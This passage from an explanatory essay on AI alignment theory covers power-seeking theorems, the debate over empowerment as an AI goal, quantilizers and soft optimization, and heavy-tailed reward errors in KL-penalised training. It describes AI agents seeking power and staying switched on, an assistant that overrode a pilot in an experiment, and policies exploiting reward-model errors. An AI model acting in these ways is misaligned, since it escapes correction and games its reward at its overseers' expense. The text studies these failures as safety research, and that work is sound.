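| 0 (lowest) | 100% | 99.995% | 75% |
| Average | 67% | 67% | 67% |

The average is the same for every rule, because each outcome gets each utility equally often and none of these rules treats one outcome specially. Softmax doesn't remove the tendency to survive, since at α = 20 the agent is more likely to survive than die even when it values death most.

The theorem is weaker evidence of danger than its title suggests. A rule that picks at random counts as tending to seek power, though it seeks nothing and would threaten no one. The theorem also counts goals but doesn't show which ones developers will give their systems, and developers don't choose goals at random. Turner and Tadepalli speculate, plausibly but outside the proof, that more capable training methods will be more retargetable, because useful systems have to accept many different goals.

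### Whether errors in the goal fade

The third commenter agreed that a tiny error in an AI's goal would lead to doom if the error grew as the AI planned further ahead. But he thought that planning uncertainty also grows, until distant outcomes are too uncertain for the exact goal to matter. In his view, plans then converge on empowerment whatever the goal, and "small mis-specifications in the utility function model converge away".

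The argument's first step, that estimates of the distant future are very noisy, is often true, but noise alone doesn't make options valuable. Suppose an agent can commit to one option now or keep ten open, and the options' values vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. If the agent will learn the values before it has to choose, the best of the ten is worth 1.54 on average, while the single option is worth 0. If it will never learn them, having ten options is worth no more than having one. So uncertainty favors empowerment only when the agent expects to know more later, whether it uses argmax or softmax.

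Agents with slightly different goals may follow the same plan for a long time and still end in different places. Suppose one AI wants diamonds and another, through a small mistake in training, wants glass that looks like diamond. Each spends 99 years acquiring mines, factories and energy, then one year making its product. The mistake doesn't change what the second AI does until the last year, when it already owns the factories.

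The last step of the argument, that convergence is good news, depends on whose empowerment the AI pursues. An AI with a slightly wrong goal would collect options for itself, which includes staying switched on, because an agent that is off can't influence anything. This is the behavior that people who worry about AI fear most. In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Cannell himself calls an agent that optimizes only its own empowerment "the pure implementation of the dangerous AI". He also concedes that an altruistic AI would seek power for itself at first, so people might be unable to tell the two apart by watching them.

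Cannell proposes that developers build an AI that maximizes *human* empowerment. He thinks this is easier than teaching it all human values, since having options helps people pursue nearly any long-term value. But developers still have to give the AI that goal, because softmax doesn't supply it.

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that resembles the brain, objected that people want fun and freedom from suffering as ends in themselves. An AI that valued these things only as routes to empowerment would want different things for people than they want for themselves. Another comment, probably also his, makes three points:

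- An AI may not have a robust concept of empowerment. The commenter had no idea how to spend a trillion dollars on empowering a pet turtle.
- Training may not instill the right motive. Someone who feels bad that another person is helpless can help, look away, or stop caring about that person.
- An AI that maximizes people's power would want them to accumulate resources and never spend them. It might even change them into people who want only that.

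Cannell replied that empowerment is meant to cover only the long term, and that the AI could learn people's short-term values directly. He also expected the AI to hand its power to people eventually. The reply helps with spending, but it brings back part of the problem of teaching values, which empowerment was supposed to avoid.

According to a comment under *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, researchers ran a small experiment in which they trained an assistant to help people land a simulated spacecraft and rewarded it partly for the pilot's empowerment. When they gave empowerment too much weight, the assistant overrode the pilot and kept the craft hovering, because landing reduces the number of places it can go next. Cannell attributed this to a poor setting and a short game. He argued that landing would be the empowering choice if the pilot had limited fuel and a life to live afterwards.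 That may be right for landing, but people also choose things that permanently reduce their options.

A further comment is an objection to the definition of empowerment. The AI could put a person in front of a machine that encrypts every button press and uses the result to determine the fate of the universe. The person's empowerment would be very high, because their actions would carry a great deal of information into the future, but they couldn't use the machine to get anything they wanted.

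### Limiting the search on purpose

Softmax's temperature limits how strongly an agent optimizes, but only as a side effect. In 2016 Jessica Taylor proposed *quantilizers*, which set a limit directly. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution over plans, such as the plans a human might carry out, and picks at random from the top fraction q, ranked by grade.

A quantilizer makes no plan more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the reference policy. If humans doing some task cause a catastrophe once in a million attempts, a quantilizer with q = 1% causes one at most once in 10,000 attempts, no matter how wrong the grader is. Softmax with a reference policy has no such limit, because it can multiply a plan's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the plan's grade.

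Take the earlier example of a flawed scorer, where one text in a thousand has a true quality of −3 and a score of 5:

| Fraction q | Share of bad texts | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 1.71 |
| 2% | 5% | 2.17 |
| 1% | 10% | 2.13 |
| 0.2% | 50% | 0.18 |
| 0.1% | 100% | −3.00 |

The best quantilizer here slightly beats best-of-100 and also beats softmax, which never exceeds about 0.7. But the designer has to choose the right q, which depends on how common the bad texts are.

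Turner and Baker ask where the base distribution and the threshold should come from. They doubt that a suitable threshold exists if the base distribution is uniform over all plans, since good plans might be rarer than plans that fool the grader. Jeremy Gillen answers that the base should imitate humans and that the threshold should follow from evidence about the grader. In his version of *soft optimization*, the designer first measures how accurate the grader is on ordinary plans. The agent then chooses the distribution over plans whose worst-case value is highest across all true goals consistent with that measurement. The result is often close to a quantilizer, but in some of his toy examples it avoids the highest grades because those grades are the least certain.

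Both methods give up capability for safety, as one commenter in the thread noted, so they don't resolve Dai's worry about competition. Gillen acknowledges that developers will be tempted to bypass the limit. The limit also weakens if the agent applies it to each action instead of each plan. Choosing from the top 10% at each of 20 steps can make a plan up to 10²⁰ times as likely as it would otherwise be. A quantilizer might also carry out a plan to build a successor with no limit.

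### Reward errors with heavy tails

Developers of language models more often rely on a KL penalty to limit the effect of errors in the reward. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this can fail completely. They write the reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of a text and X is the error. Whether the penalty fails depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. An error is *heavy-tailed* if its chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential in x, and *light-tailed* otherwise.

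Suppose the error exceeds x in one out of every x² texts, for any x of at least 1. Errors above 1,000 then occur in one text in a million. A policy that produces them in one text in a hundred raises the average reward by about 10 or more, at a KL divergence of 0.08. A policy that produces errors above a million in one text in 100,000 raises the average reward by at least as much, at a divergence of 0.00015. If the error instead followed a bell curve with standard deviation 1, raising the average error by 10 would require a divergence of at least 50.

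With a heavy-tailed reward U, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the reference policy. Nearly all its texts are ordinary, so if the true value is light-tailed, the average true value hardly improves. Raising the temperature α can't help, because the average of exp(U/α) is infinite at every temperature and so no softmax policy exists.

Results are much better when the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the true value is also light-tailed and has no upper limit, the average true value of the best policy grows without limit as α goes to 0, so the agent does better the harder it optimizes.

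In tests of two openly available reward models, the rewards mostly looked light-tailed. Rewards for 16,000 texts from a chat model roughly followed a bell curve. Results for random strings of tokens were less clear for one of the two models. Another test searched for strings with extremely high rewards. A policy that used the best one 1% of the time would raise the average reward by less than 0.03, at a divergence of about 13.

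These were small models by today's standards, and later reward models could behave differently. The error on a text of limited length also can't be infinitely large, so the theorems apply only approximately. Even if the errors have heavy tails, training might not find the policies that exploit them, and capping the reward prevents the failure. But Kwa and colleagues point out that errors in practice are probably not independent of true value, so the reassuring theorem may not apply either.

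Heavy tails also limit how useful a quantilizer can be. Picking from the top fraction q is the same as accepting only texts above some score. Kwa and colleagues prove that as this threshold rises, the average true value falls back to the reference policy's average if the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the true value's. With the error described above and a true value that follows a standard bell curve, the average true value is about 0.7 for the top 10% of texts, about 0.2 for the top 1% and about 0.02 for the top 0.01%. Taylor's limit on harm still holds, but stricter selection makes the agent less useful.
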